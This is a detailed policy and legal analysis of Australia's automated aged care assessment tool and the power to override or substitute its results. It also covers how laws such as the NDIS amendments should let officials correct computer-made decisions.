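Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe a calculation in three layers. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well their existing help meets their needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make one person's case more complex than another's even when their abilities and help are similar. For Rose, whom the program put at level 3, being unable to shower alone would belong to the first layer, and a daughter's help at weekends to the second. Memory loss might belong to the third.

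The third layer uses regression equations, which are formulas whose weights come from statistical patterns in past data. The department built the algorithm on 22,002 assessments it collected in a three-month trial that began in April 2023.

Assessors collect the information. An assessment delegate then issues the decision, using powers under the Act to approve the person's access to care.

### The instructions of 31 October 2025

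The department prepared talking points for calls to assessment organisations on 31 October 2025, the day before the program began. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care at home. For ongoing home support, they had to accept the tool's result. An accompanying email gave moving somebody from level 3 to level 4 as an example of what assessors should not do.

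The software still had an override function, but assessors would have to enter a reason to use it. The department planned to monitor how often they overrode the result and take a "supportive and educational approach" with organisations that departed from the guidance. The restriction therefore depended on the department's view of the law, which its staff had put into an instruction manual. The prepared answers allowed no exception for First Nations people, although they encouraged assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests within the IAT.

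Many assessors had expected an override, which the department had promised them in early guidance, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026).

### Whether section 81-10 allows only one level

The legal obstacle to overriding the tool's outcome was section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which sets the criteria for each classification level. Section 78 of the Act requires officials to follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the Rules when making classification decisions. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told assessment organisations that the criteria were "prescriptive" and did not allow an ongoing level different from the tool's outcome. It described this as "clear legal guidance", but withheld several pages from the released papers under the exemption for legal advice, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

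The first part of the department's reading is fairly strong. If the Rules define level 3 by a set of facts and Rose's circumstances match them, a delegate who gives her level 5 out of sympathy is not following the Rules. Someone who thinks the criteria are too harsh would need to have them changed. Leah was in the same position as Rose when her employer paid her twice in one week and the benefit formula allowed only $220.

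However, the department then treated the level that the Rules require as the same as the level that the tool produces. If an assessor ticks the wrong box or the software loses an answer, the Rules may require level 5 while the tool produces level 3. If the tool's outcome were correct by definition, the System Governor could never replace a classification. Parliament can't have intended that, since section 582(4) covers every kind of action that a program takes under the Act, and rules made under an Act can't remove a power that the Act confers.

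A further doubt arises from an internal email of 19 October 2025, in which an official wrote that the Rules "spell out the first two layers" of the algorithm, but that the regression equations in the third layer "are not specified in the Rules". The official added that the department had taken the same approach with the algorithm that classifies people in residential care. The email was about outside scrutiny of the algorithm, not overrides, so it is better evidence of what the Rules contained than of what they meant.

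If the equations are not in the Rules, their legal force depends on how section 81-10 deals with compounding factors. If the section adopts the results of the department's equations by reference, the equations would bind everyone, and only one level would still be lawful for Rose. But if the section only requires the decision-maker to take compounding factors into account, the decision-maker would have to judge how much weight to give Rose's memory loss. The equations would then be a departmental policy for making that judgement, and a delegate who considered her case individually could lawfully reach another level. Applying the equations without exception could fetter the discretion.

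The department's position seems strongest for the first two layers, because an assessor had no authority to depart from criteria written into the Rules, even if the assessor disagreed with them. For the third layer, the claim that only the tool's level was lawful depends on whether the wording of section 81-10 gives the unpublished equations legal effect.

### What the System Governor could already correct

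If an assessor wrongly records that a person can shower alone, or a programmer mistypes one of the criteria in the Rules, the person's funding level is "not correct" and the System Governor can replace it. If the equations work as the department designed them but give memory loss less weight than a doctor would, the System Governor can call the result incorrect only if the Rules do not set that weight.

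Many of the complaints seem to have been about the weight the tool gave to people's conditions. The guide's assurance that the System Governor can always override an incorrect action would have helped those people very little. It would have been more useful to people whose assessors had entered something wrongly, but only if they knew about it. The talking points include a question about what happens if the client, the assessor or the delegate disagrees with the tool. The answer mentions only the right to ask for reconsideration within 28 days, and nothing in the unredacted papers refers to section 582.

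The talking points also told delegates to request corrections to assessment errors within 42 days of the original decision. Section 582 has no such limit, so a family that discovers a wrong answer 60 days after the decision may be too late for that correction but can still ask the System Governor to substitute the right level.

There was also some confusion about whether the algorithm or a delegate had made the decision. In its formal statement of automated actions, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing lists ongoing home support classifications as automated, and contrasts them with classifications that a delegate makes. But an email between senior officials on 14 October 2025 described assessment delegates as making these decisions "in practice", based on information in the tool. If a delegate makes the decision and merely adopts the algorithm's figure, the System Governor has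 no computer decision to replace. The statement is better evidence than the email, because the Act requires the department to publish it and it refers to actual arrangements made under section 582. An agency that had relied on the statement would also have difficulty telling Rose later that a human had decided her level.

Rose would have had trouble proving an error in any case, because nobody outside the department could recalculate her level without the third-layer equations. Leah needs only a payslip and a few minutes of arithmetic to check her payment.

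### Nearly a thousand requests for review

From November 2025 to 16 June 2026, people asked for reviews of 989 IAT decisions, according to HelloCare. In all of 2024–25, under the previous assessment framework, there were 170 requests. The monthly rate rose from about 14 to about 130.

Requests for review were still few compared with assessments. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, later said he expected about half a million assessments in the year. At that rate there would have been roughly 300,000 by mid-June, or about one request for every 300 assessments. The government cited the low rate as evidence that the system was working. People in the sector replied that many older people and their families found the review process unfamiliar and hard to use. This is also plausible, because a person has to give reasons for the request, and few people can explain what is wrong with a calculation they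 have not seen.

The Aged Care Guide, another news site for the sector, reports the results of 541 requests. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions, varied or set aside 132, and found that 102 requests had no legal standing. People withdrew the other 215. If all 541 were among the 989 requests, about 450 people were still waiting. Both sets of figures come from the trade press and may differ from the department's own count.

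Reviewers decided 224 requests on their merits and changed the result in 59% of them. Because people chose to ask for these reviews, and some may have sent in new evidence, the figure is not an estimate of how often the tool is wrong.

The 59% is hard to reconcile with the view that only the tool's level was lawful, unless assessors' answers were often wrong. Section 81-10 binds reviewers as well as assessors, so if the department's reading was right, reviewers could not have raised a classification just because the algorithm seemed harsh. They would have had to rely on different facts, or change a priority category instead of a funding level. Where a reviewer found that the assessor's answers had been wrong from the start, the System Governor could probably have replaced the level without making the person apply for a review.

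In April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments. The Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed it on 22 April and said that human oversight, transparency and review were essential to protecting older people (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

### A second chance to enter the answers

The first general change, on 29 June, allowed delegates to return an assessment to the assessor, who could amend the answers and run the algorithm again before the final decision. Until then, assessors could not edit an assessment after finalising it, even if they noticed a mistake. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* based its account on training materials for assessment agencies, under which delegates would be able to see both the original and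 revised outcomes.

Returning an assessment lets the assessor change the answers before there is a decision to replace, but the assessor still has to accept the resulting level. It is therefore neither an assessor override nor a substitution power. If Rose's assessor forgot to record that she can't shower alone, returning the assessment would get her the right level from the start, without a 90-day wait for reconsideration. If the assessor recorded everything properly and still thinks level 3 is too low, returning it doesn't help.

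Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the change "a potential workaround" that would spare the department from admitting a problem. Earlier in June, the department had begun showing assessors more about how their answers affect the result. An assessor who knows which answers raise the level, and can reopen the form, may be tempted to adjust them until the level looks right, which the department presumably would not want. The person might get suitable care, but the record of their abilities would be less reliable, including for anyone using it later to improve the algorithm. An open override with written reasons would at least show where assessors disagreed with the tool.

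### The Senate's bill and the minister's alternative

Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced a bill in June to restore the assessor override. According to HelloCare, the bill would let assessors change the tool's result if, in their clinical judgement, it was inaccurate. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool and professional judgement had each contributed, and anybody assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm was wrong could be reassessed. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* describes the override as applying where the tool has "under-identified" a person's needs or priority. On that description, the override resembles the one-way power in the Migration Act, because assessors could raise a person's level but not lower it.

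The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026. The Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) names the Greens, the Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock as its sponsors, and only Labor voted against it. To become law, the bill also needs the support of the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

Mr Rae offered an alternative the same morning. He planned to let assessment delegates escalate cases to the System Governor, who could then exercise discretion over the result (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). He expected this to help only a "small number of people for whom the tool doesn't neatly capture their needs".

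Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, welcomed the announcement, which it said would allow human intervention when the outcome was "clearly incorrect", for both classification and priority. Taken literally, that would have given older people less than they already had, because the System Governor could already replace an outcome that was "not correct", whether or not the mistake was clear. The promise was new only if "incorrect" included results that followed the Rules but did not suit the person, or if delegates would have a duty to pass cases on. Ageing Australia's chief executive, Tom Symondson, seems to have meant the first, since he spoke of giving the System Governor "the final say" so that people would be making decisions about people. The department's guide had already described the System Governor's position in much the same way.

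### The department's case

The department's main argument was consistency. It told assessors that the algorithm gives the same funding to people with similar characteristics and needs. Two equally frail women should not receive different funding because one has a more generous assessor or a son who can argue her case. This is a serious argument, because people with more education and support are often better at persuading officials, and they could press for an override if assessors were able to grant one.

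The department also pointed out that funding for aged care is limited. If assessors raise funding levels freely and the budget stays the same, other people will get less or wait longer. An assessor who visits Rose can see what she needs, but not what people further down the queue need. A common formula is a defensible way to divide the money among all of them.

The department denied removing clinical judgement. Assessors used their judgement when questioning and observing people and when choosing among the tool's 11 validated clinical tests. Anyone who disagreed with the result could ask for reconsideration. The department's data included more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to revise the algorithm after the 2023 trial.

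The minister also argued that the new system was faster. In an interview reported in October in The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026), he said the median wait for an assessment had fallen to less than a month, from as long as 10 months under the old system. People with urgent priority were getting their home care packages in less than a month, and those with high priority in just over a month. The comparison of assessment waits exaggerates the improvement because it sets a median against a worst case. Shorter waits matter to a person who needs help washing now, but they don't show that the resulting levels were right.

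His claims about the Senate bill were weaker. He said it would cost "in the order of $6 to $11 billion" and add about five months to waiting times, figures that Egan called unsubstantiated. His figures are also hard to reconcile with his statement that the tool failed to capture the needs of only a small number of people, since a few overrides could not cost billions of dollars. The estimate makes sense only if assessors would have raised a great many levels, either because they were likely to be far too generous or because they widely disagreed with the algorithm. The bill also gave everybody assessed since November a right to reassessment, which might explain part of the delay, but Parliament could have enacted the override without that provision.

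### The critics' case

Some complaints came from people with motor neurone disease, which progressively paralyses the muscles and is usually fatal within a few years. Senator Ruston referred to patients who were told they needed less care as their condition got worse. On 4 June 2026, after months of defending the tool, Mr Rae announced a priority pathway for people with the disease. He also said he was not satisfied with how the tool set priorities and had asked the department for findings within three months.

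The pathway shows a weakness in the argument for consistency. Treating similar people alike is fair only if the tool's questions capture how people differ. If they don't capture how fast a disease progresses, the algorithm will treat a man who will lose the use of his hands within months like a man whose condition has been stable for years. The government corrected this for one named disease. People with other fast-progressing illnesses would need another exception or a way for a human to act on what the tool missed.

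Other people received lower levels of support than they already had, and Ageing Australia gave the government over 150 examples of older people struggling with the system. The examples show that the tool produced results that experienced providers found hard to defend, but not how common those results were, because providers collected the examples from people with complaints.

Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 tests has an error rate, and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. If an assessor used all 11, and each had an independent 5% chance of giving a wrong score, the chance of at least one wrong score would be 43%. But assessors use only the tests that a case requires, and one wrong score need not change the funding level. The article's more important criticism is that there were no studies of how well the assessments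 predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them. Without such studies, the department could show that the algorithm was consistent, but not that the funding levels were adequate.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the data from the 2023 trial, and later released the review. The consultants considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would operate alongside funding assessments. They wrote that it was prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it determine funding. They did not examine whether it would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker, and treated the department's option of keeping one as important to their opinion.

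They also found gaps in the data. Assessors used the tests for incontinence and depression in fewer than 3% of cases, or at most about 660 of the 22,002, probably because few people met the criteria. Assessors seldom tested cognition in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. A large number of cases can therefore include little evidence about the people with the most complicated needs, who are also the most likely to depend on the third layer of the calculation.

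HelloCare reports that, according to evidence at Senate hearings, the department never trialled the algorithm in its final form and did not consult providers or consumer advocates before removing the override. HelloCare (2026) separately reported that Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions. The group had wanted a tool that took account of assessors' notes and adjustments. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt, an automated scheme that raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients.

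The two sides disagreed partly because the department worried about assessors giving people more than the criteria justified, while its critics worried that the criteria gave people too little. An override reduces the risk of giving too little but increases the risk of giving too much, and nobody had published the figures needed to compare the two.

### The Ombudsman's report of October 2026

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation, published on 26 October 2026, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the Ombudsman's findings that public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers produced a result, and that the department had failed to comply with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt. One was for government to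 explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules and algorithms behind them, and give people a way to have them reviewed. The other was to make a body responsible for monitoring and auditing such decisions.

The Ombudsman agreed with the department that current law gave assessors no authority to replace the tool's results, but found that the department had introduced and run the system unreasonably. The Weekly Times reports that the Ombudsman found no meaningful risk assessment before the launch. The department relied on trials and consultations that had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

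The Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, the official who wrote about the third layer had told colleagues that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both statements can be true, because the department could inspect its own equations but Rose, her assessor and outside experts could not. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether experts could use this information to reproduce people's results. If they can, someone in Rose's position will be able to check for the first time whether a level is "not correct".

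The Ombudsman did not examine whether the tool's results were clinically right, and gave no error rate. The investigation found real unfair outcomes, but these could have affected one person in a hundred or one in five. The department's claim that the tool was more accurate than the system it replaced is also uncertain.

The Ombudsman recommended legislation to let assessment delegates substitute a different decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. News reports called this a human override. It differs from what the Senate had voted for because the power would belong to the delegate, not to the assessor who visits the person. It is closer to the substitution power in section 582(4), but with much wider grounds, since the delegate would not have to find anything incorrect.

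The two parts of that trigger would probably work differently. Clinicians can disagree about whether a level is clinically inappropriate, but they have professional standards to argue from. "Best interests" could cover almost everyone, because more help is nearly always in the interests of a person who needs some. The department could fairly object that a delegate who took those words literally would never have a reason to leave a low level in place. The section 81-10 problem would also need to be fixed, because if the Rules still allowed only one level for Rose, a delegate might agree that level 3 was inappropriate and have no other lawful level to give her.

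The government accepted six of the Ombudsman's 10 recommendations. The department "noted" the recommendation on substitution, without committing to act on it. Mr Rae said the department had accepted the remaining recommendations "at least in principle", and that the Ombudsman had written the report before some of the government's changes took effect.

### The route due to open in January 2027

By then Parliament had enacted the government's alternative, the escalation pathway. The Weekly Times reported in late October that it had become law in the last sitting week. The pathway was apparently part of the aged care legislation that passed on 15 October with support from both major parties, although Xinhua's *Australian gov't to establish first dedicated commissioner for Indigenous aged care* (2026) covered only the new commissioner created by that legislation. The pathway is due to start on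 11 January 2027.

If an assessor advises that the IAT is unsuitable because it cannot properly assess a person's complex conditions, a delegate in the department can accept that advice. The person then gets what Mr Rae called "an alternate clinically informed approach". As described here, the test is now whether the tool suits the person, rather than whether the result is "clearly incorrect", the phrase used for the announcement in July. An assessor may be able to judge whether the tool is suitable before seeing any result.

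This could solve the legal problem for those who qualify, because a different method of classification would not have to produce the tool's level. But it leaves out people with fairly ordinary conditions whose assessors think the result is too low. When the interviewer, Patricia Karvelas, raised this, Mr Rae replied that there had "always been human oversight" because a person carries out every assessment. He also said, correctly, that escalation and override were "importantly different". An override lets an assessor who disagrees change the result, whereas the new pathway lets the assessor make a case to somebody else, who may refuse.

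| Measure | Who can act | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution under section 582(4) | The System Governor or a delegate | A program's action that is "not correct" | In force since 1 November 2025 |
| Returned assessments | The assessor, after a delegate returns the form | Mistakes or omissions in the answers | Available from 29 June 2026 |
| The Senate's bill | The assessor | A result that the assessor judges inaccurate or too low | Passed the Senate on 2 July 2026; not law |
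| The Ombudsman's proposal | An assessment delegate | A result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests | Noted by the department |
| The exceptional-circumstances route | A delegate, on the assessor's advice | Complex conditions that the tool cannot properly assess | Due to start on 11 January 2027 |

The new pathway did not satisfy the Senate committee examining aged care. In an interim report in November, the committee called for immediate legislative changes to let human assessors override the algorithm, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). It concluded that flawed automated scoring was severely delaying care and driving up costs, and that older people were ending up in hospital before the support they needed arrived. The committee went further than the Ombudsman, who had not tested the scoring. Delays can also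 have other causes, such as a shortage of funded places, which an assessor override would do little to fix.

The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets classifications and priorities, with a report due in Parliament in the first half of 2027. To settle the argument about accuracy, the reviewers would need clinicians to assess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results. Until somebody does that, neither the minister nor his critics can say how many people are in Rose's position.

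## Drafting a power that works

In its November 2025 guidance note, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, says it expects new computer-decision clauses to let the official who arranges for the program's use replace any decision that is not the correct or preferable one. The note is not official policy and agencies can depart from it, but an agency that wanted a clause like section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act, which has no such power, would presumably have to explain why.

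The note gives a definite answer only on the trigger and on who should hold the power. It lists questions for the agency to consider on time limits, requests and merits review. It doesn't mention whether the new decision can leave a person worse off, or when that decision takes effect. An agency could follow the note closely and still produce little more than section 3GC with a wider trigger.

### What the Senate asks for

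The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Bills checks every bill for its effect on people's rights. Its *Principle (iii): Inadequate review of decisions* sets out what the government should explain when a bill allows automated decisions. This includes why those decisions need automation, how the agency will still meet ordinary legal requirements, such as applying policy flexibly, and what safeguards there are against legal error, including whether they are "contained in law or policy". A substitution power is a safeguard in law, while a promise to look into complaints is usually only policy, which an agency can drop without asking Parliament.

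The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Bills is more concerned about a power when an official need not even consider using it, according to its *Guidelines* (2022). Section 495B of the Migration Act is a clear example of such a power. The committee also generally expects agencies to delegate powers only to named office holders or senior executives. This rule is sensible for most powers but awkward for correcting computer errors, because the staff who recognise a wrong result tend to be more junior. The guidelines allow wider delegation if the government explains why it is appropriate and what training the delegates have.

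In biosecurity, for example, the government relied on substitution to answer such questions. A 2023 determination allowed a program to decide whether ships heading for Australia must supply extra information, for instance about seasonal pests or sick passengers. iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity* reports that a Senate committee criticised the lack of public justification for this and a similar migration measure. The responsible minister gave the committee detailed answers about the biosecurity safeguards, but the committee thought the government should have published them at the start.

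The Director of Biosecurity's *Replacement Explanatory Statement* (2023) calls the substitution power in section 541A an "important safeguard" and gives the example of a ship with sick passengers that loses its telecommunications and cannot update its health report. The program has no record of the illness, so it decides not to ask for more information. A biosecurity officer can then substitute a decision to ask for it.

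The example shows the value of a wide trigger, since the program worked properly with the data it had. But the outage also stops the ship from telling the department about the sick passengers, so the officer has to hear about them some other way. The department has a feedback channel for people affected by the program's decisions, audits those decisions and records each substitution. The power to correct a decision is in law, but section 541A leaves these measures to policy. The lack of a legal requirement matters because no tribunal reviews these decisions on their merits, and a ship's master who ignores a mistaken demand for information may face a civil penalty.

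### The trigger and the holder

A power to replace "incorrect" decisions covers plain mistakes, but may not help a person when the law allows more than one decision and the program made a poor one. The wording "not the correct or preferable decision" covers that person too, and lets an official provide what the tribunal might otherwise order months later. The risk is that officials will reopen reasonable decisions because they would have chosen differently. The Migration Act's requirement of a certified malfunction avoids that risk, but excludes so many ordinary errors that it is hard to recommend. The "best interests" ground that the Commonwealth Ombudsman proposed for aged care is too broad, because it excludes almost nobody.

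The wider standard is more burdensome only where a program applies a fixed rule to a discretionary decision. Those are also the cases where a person is most likely to have circumstances that the rule's drafters did not foresee.

Giving only the head of an agency the power to replace decisions makes one person clearly responsible and should keep decisions consistent, but it may create a long queue. The guidance note suggests limiting who can start using a program, often by barring delegation altogether. If a drafter applies that bar to the whole section, it will also stop staff from correcting the program's mistakes. The Aged Care Act avoids this by allowing wider delegation of the power to replace decisions.

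### Requests and deadlines

An agency with no duty to consider requests can spend its time on the errors that affect the most people, but it can also leave a letter like Leah's unanswered. A duty to answer each request prevents this, though it may lead people who have already had a proper answer to keep writing. To limit that, the drafter can let officials refuse a second request that contains nothing new.

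A clause that sets a fixed period for answering, such as 28 days, and makes refusals reviewable would meet both of the Administrative Review Tribunal Act's conditions for treating silence as a refusal. An agency could then not avoid the tribunal by failing to answer. The drafter should also choose between "may" and "must" for the replacement, because the courts have read similar words in different ways.

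A time limit that applies only to replacing a decision with a less favourable one is simpler than a limit that starts when an official discovers the error, and it protects the people who need it. Starting the limit at discovery would give some protection to reliance while allowing old faults to be corrected, but an agency could prolong its power by not looking very hard for errors, and an affected person would struggle to prove when anybody first knew.

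### Whether a correction can make someone worse off

A one-way power like the Migration Act's lets people report mistakes without fear of losing money, but it does not help the agency correct overpayments, which can be large. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) cites an audit of the system that calculates Australia's age pension. The audit estimated underpayments of $1.33 billion and overpayments of $3.67 billion between July 2021 and June 2024. The computer may not have caused all these errors, but a one-way power would have left almost three quarters of the total uncorrected.

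Brennan and her co-authors, of the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute, would allow an official to replace a beneficial decision with a detrimental one only on clear and justifiable grounds. Officials could disagree about which grounds qualify. A drafter can give firmer protection by giving the affected person a chance to respond, setting a deadline and preventing the official from backdating a reduction.

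The drafting approaches above do not work well when a decision affects two people with opposing interests. For example, extending a patent benefits its owner but harms a manufacturer waiting to make a cheaper version. A scheme covering such decisions needs a deadline that applies to both parties and a right for each to be heard.

### Notice, review and reporting

The guidance note recommends telling people when an automated system has made a decision about them. They need similar notice, with reasons, when an official replaces that decision, or they may not know what to challenge. Drafters sometimes provide that a decision is valid even without notice, as in aged care, so that a missing letter doesn't undo a person's increase. The Senate committee examines such clauses closely because they can leave a court with nothing to enforce. A drafter could instead provide that an increase takes effect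 even without notice, but a reduction takes effect only once the person receives it.

Making a refusal to substitute a decision reviewable helps people who missed the deadline for challenging the original decision. It can also make that deadline almost meaningless, because someone three years late could request a substitution, be refused and take the refusal to the tribunal. A time limit on requests would prevent this without stopping the agency from correcting old errors on its own initiative.

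Reporting takes little work if the agency's software records each replacement. Nobody can interpret the number of replacements on its own, so the clause should also require the agency to publish the numbers of computer decisions and requests. Brennan and her co-authors also want agencies to commission independent tests before and after launching a system and to publish the error rates. That would help more than any count of replacements, but it may belong in a separate section on testing.

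### Two model clauses and one wrong decision

A minimal clause for a payment scheme could be a single sentence:

> The Secretary may replace a computer program's decision with another decision if satisfied that the program's decision is incorrect.

A strong clause needs more:

> (1) If the Secretary is satisfied that a computer program's decision is not the correct or preferable one, the Secretary:
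>
> (a) must replace it, if the new decision would be more favourable to the person affected; and
>
> (b) may replace it in any other case, but only within 12 months.
>
> (2) The person may ask for a replacement within 12 months after receiving notice of the program's decision. The Secretary must answer within 28 days and give reasons.
>
> (3) A more favourable decision takes effect from the day of the program's decision. Before making any other replacement, the Secretary must give the person 14 days to respond. That replacement takes effect when the person receives written notice of it.
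>
> (4) The tribunal may review a replacement or a refusal to make one. Failure to answer a request in time counts as a refusal.
>
> (5) The Secretary may delegate these powers and duties to any officer trained to make the original decision.
>
> (6) Each year the Secretary must publish the number of computer decisions, requests and replacements for each kind of decision.

Suppose again that a clerk's typing error leaves Leah with $170 a week from 2 February 2026. On 2 March she writes to the agency and encloses her payslips and receipts for her son's medicine. An official who read the letter would correct her income and disregard all $60 of the medical costs, which would bring her payment to $380.

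| | Minimal clause | Strong clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who can correct it | The Secretary, or a delegate if another provision allows delegation | A trained officer to whom the Secretary has delegated the power |
| Answer to Leah's letter | No deadline, and perhaps no answer | By 30 March, with reasons |
| New payment, if the official acts | $380 a week | $380 a week |
| Arrears, if the official acts on 30 March | Uncertain, possibly none | $1,680, or eight weeks at $210 |
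| If the official refuses or does not answer | A court challenge with uncertain prospects | Tribunal review |
| Public record | None required | One request and one replacement |

The trigger makes no difference here, because $170 is wrong on either test. Once satisfied that it is wrong, the official makes a fresh decision and can consider the medicine under either clause. The trigger would matter if the clerk had typed the right income and the program had paid $350. Under the minimal clause, the official would first have to decide whether a decision made without considering the discretion is "incorrect". Under the strong clause, the official would only need to conclude that $380 was preferable.

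The strong clause also protects Leah's neighbour more, at some public expense. If an official discovers after 26 weeks that the program has been overpaying the neighbour by $20 a week, the neighbour keeps the $520 and moves to the lower rate only after a chance to respond. If nobody notices for two years, the 12-month limit will have passed, and the agency will need another power to reduce the payment. A scheme without such a power should have a longer limit, or no limit for reductions that affect only future payments.

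### The new power in the disability scheme

In August 2026, Parliament enacted a clause that falls between these two models. It applies to the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. The bill passed on 19 August, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026), and received assent on 20 August. Its automation provisions started on 27 August.

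The new section 59B lets the chief executive (CEO) of the agency that runs the scheme arrange for programs to take actions that involve a discretion or an evaluative judgement. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the CEO must first make a "standard operating procedure instrument" that identifies circumstances in which the CEO would always decide the matter in a particular way. A program must be able to establish objectively whether those circumstances exist, and a person decides any other case. For example, a program might approve a claim for equipment if the item is cheap, appears on an approved list and fits the participant's plan.

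In effect, the CEO exercises the discretion in advance and the program applies the result. This is much safer than leaving the discretion to the program, but a participant might match every listed circumstance and still have an unusual reason for a different outcome. The program would not refer that case to a person, so the participant would depend on review or substitution.

Brennan and her co-authors wrote that, to their knowledge, no Australian law had explicitly authorised the automation of discretionary decisions before. The biosecurity determination came close, because the Director of Biosecurity described the decisions it covers as "discretionary in nature" and section 541A allows a program to make them without anyone forming a state of mind. The NDIS provisions deal with the issue more openly and attach more conditions. They also affect people's disability support, so a mistake may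 do more harm than a biosecurity mistake such as giving a ship an unnecessary questionnaire.

#### How the substitution power compares

Under subsection 59B(7), the CEO may replace a program's action if satisfied that it "is not correct or preferable". The Office of Parliamentary Counsel refers to a decision that is "not *the* correct or preferable one", which is the tribunal's standard. Without "the", someone could argue that the CEO can replace an action only if it is neither correct nor preferable, and so cannot replace a lawful but poor choice. A court would probably reject that argument, since the memorandum treats the phrase as the ordinary merits standard, but using the full phrase would have prevented the argument.

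The rules on effective dates match those in aged care, so forgetting to set a date can backdate a reduction here too. Participants have some protection if this creates a debt. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) explains that the agency must notify them of a debt and give them 28 days to respond, and that it can waive debts under $500 that would cost too much to recover.

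The weakest part is the choice of who holds the power. Brennan and her co-authors pointed out that the bill as introduced barred the CEO from delegating the substitution power, and predicted backlogs in the CEO's office. The restriction seems to have survived, since the later memorandum still refers to "non-delegable requirements on the CEO". The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day. If programs decided all of them and got one in 10,000 wrong, the CEO would have to correct 66 mistakes a day. The CEO could replace a large group of decisions that shared one fault, but could hardly study 66 unrelated complaints a day.

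According to the memorandum, the ban on delegating the power to arrange automation is meant to ensure the highest level of oversight. That justifies requiring the CEO to approve a program, but it is a poor reason to make the CEO correct each of the program's errors. Staff may be able to correct some errors themselves, because subsection 59B(10) preserves the CEO's ordinary powers. If a delegate can use one of those powers to pay a claim that the program wrongly rejected, the participant does not need a substituted decision. The Act does not specify whether a delegate can do this after the program has decided.

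The power also includes no duty to consider requests to use it. The memorandum directs people who think a program made an error to the agency's complaints system, and states that substitution is not an alternative to merits review. Automating an action does not create a right of review where none exists, so a participant affected by such an action can only complain. Brennan and her co-authors feared that internal review would also suffer, because the CEO could not normally review the CEO's own decisions. Subsection 59B(6) partly addresses this by allowing the CEO to review a decision that a program made in the CEO's name.

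The Act does better than most on publicity. Notices must disclose that a program took the action, and the annual report must include information about substitutions. The government also agreed to an amendment that requires the CEO to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026*, 2026). A week gives participants some warning but leaves little time to find a mistake in the rules and have it fixed.

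### One framework for all agencies

The NDIS clause continues the practice of giving each Act its own rules. In recommendation 17.1, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government in 2023 to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The same recommendation contains the standards on explanation, publication and review that the Commonwealth Ombudsman found the health department had not met in aged care. The NDIS provisions partly meet the recommendation, because the operating procedure instrument makes some of the program's rules public. But they can't provide a consistent framework across government services, because they cover only one scheme.

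Kate Chaney MP's private member's bill, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), would set a single mandatory standard for the whole government. It would require openness about where agencies use automation, a fast right to review, and human oversight and override for high-risk decisions. It would also create a public register of automated systems, overseen by the Commonwealth Ombudsman. Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) cites findings that at least 23 agencies used automated decision-making but only four explicitly disclosed it on their websites.

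Limiting an override to high-risk decisions keeps costs down, but someone must decide which decisions qualify. Aged care funding decisions surely would. An entry in a register of doctors' placements might not, although the doctor in Dubbo and several hundred patients could lose money because of it. A general law could avoid this gap by giving officials a simple power to replace any computer decision and reserving the more expensive duties for high-risk ones.

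The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own framework. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, the planned law would contain standard provisions that apply when another Act or a legislative instrument triggers them. The government already uses this method for its regulators' investigation and enforcement powers. In September 2026, more than three years after the royal commission reported, a spokesperson for the Attorney-General said consultations were continuing.

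The difference between "mandatory" and "triggered" matters most for old clauses. If the planned law included a substitution power, section 6A would gain it only when Parliament or a minister applied the framework to social security. Chaney's approach would not depend on that step. However, the trigger method lets the government check each older scheme for conflicts, such as existing deadlines or review rights, before applying the standard rules. The risk is that nobody does this. Brennan and her co-authors recommend an audit of all existing clauses, which would at least produce a list of the ones to fix first.

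### The objection from consistency and cost

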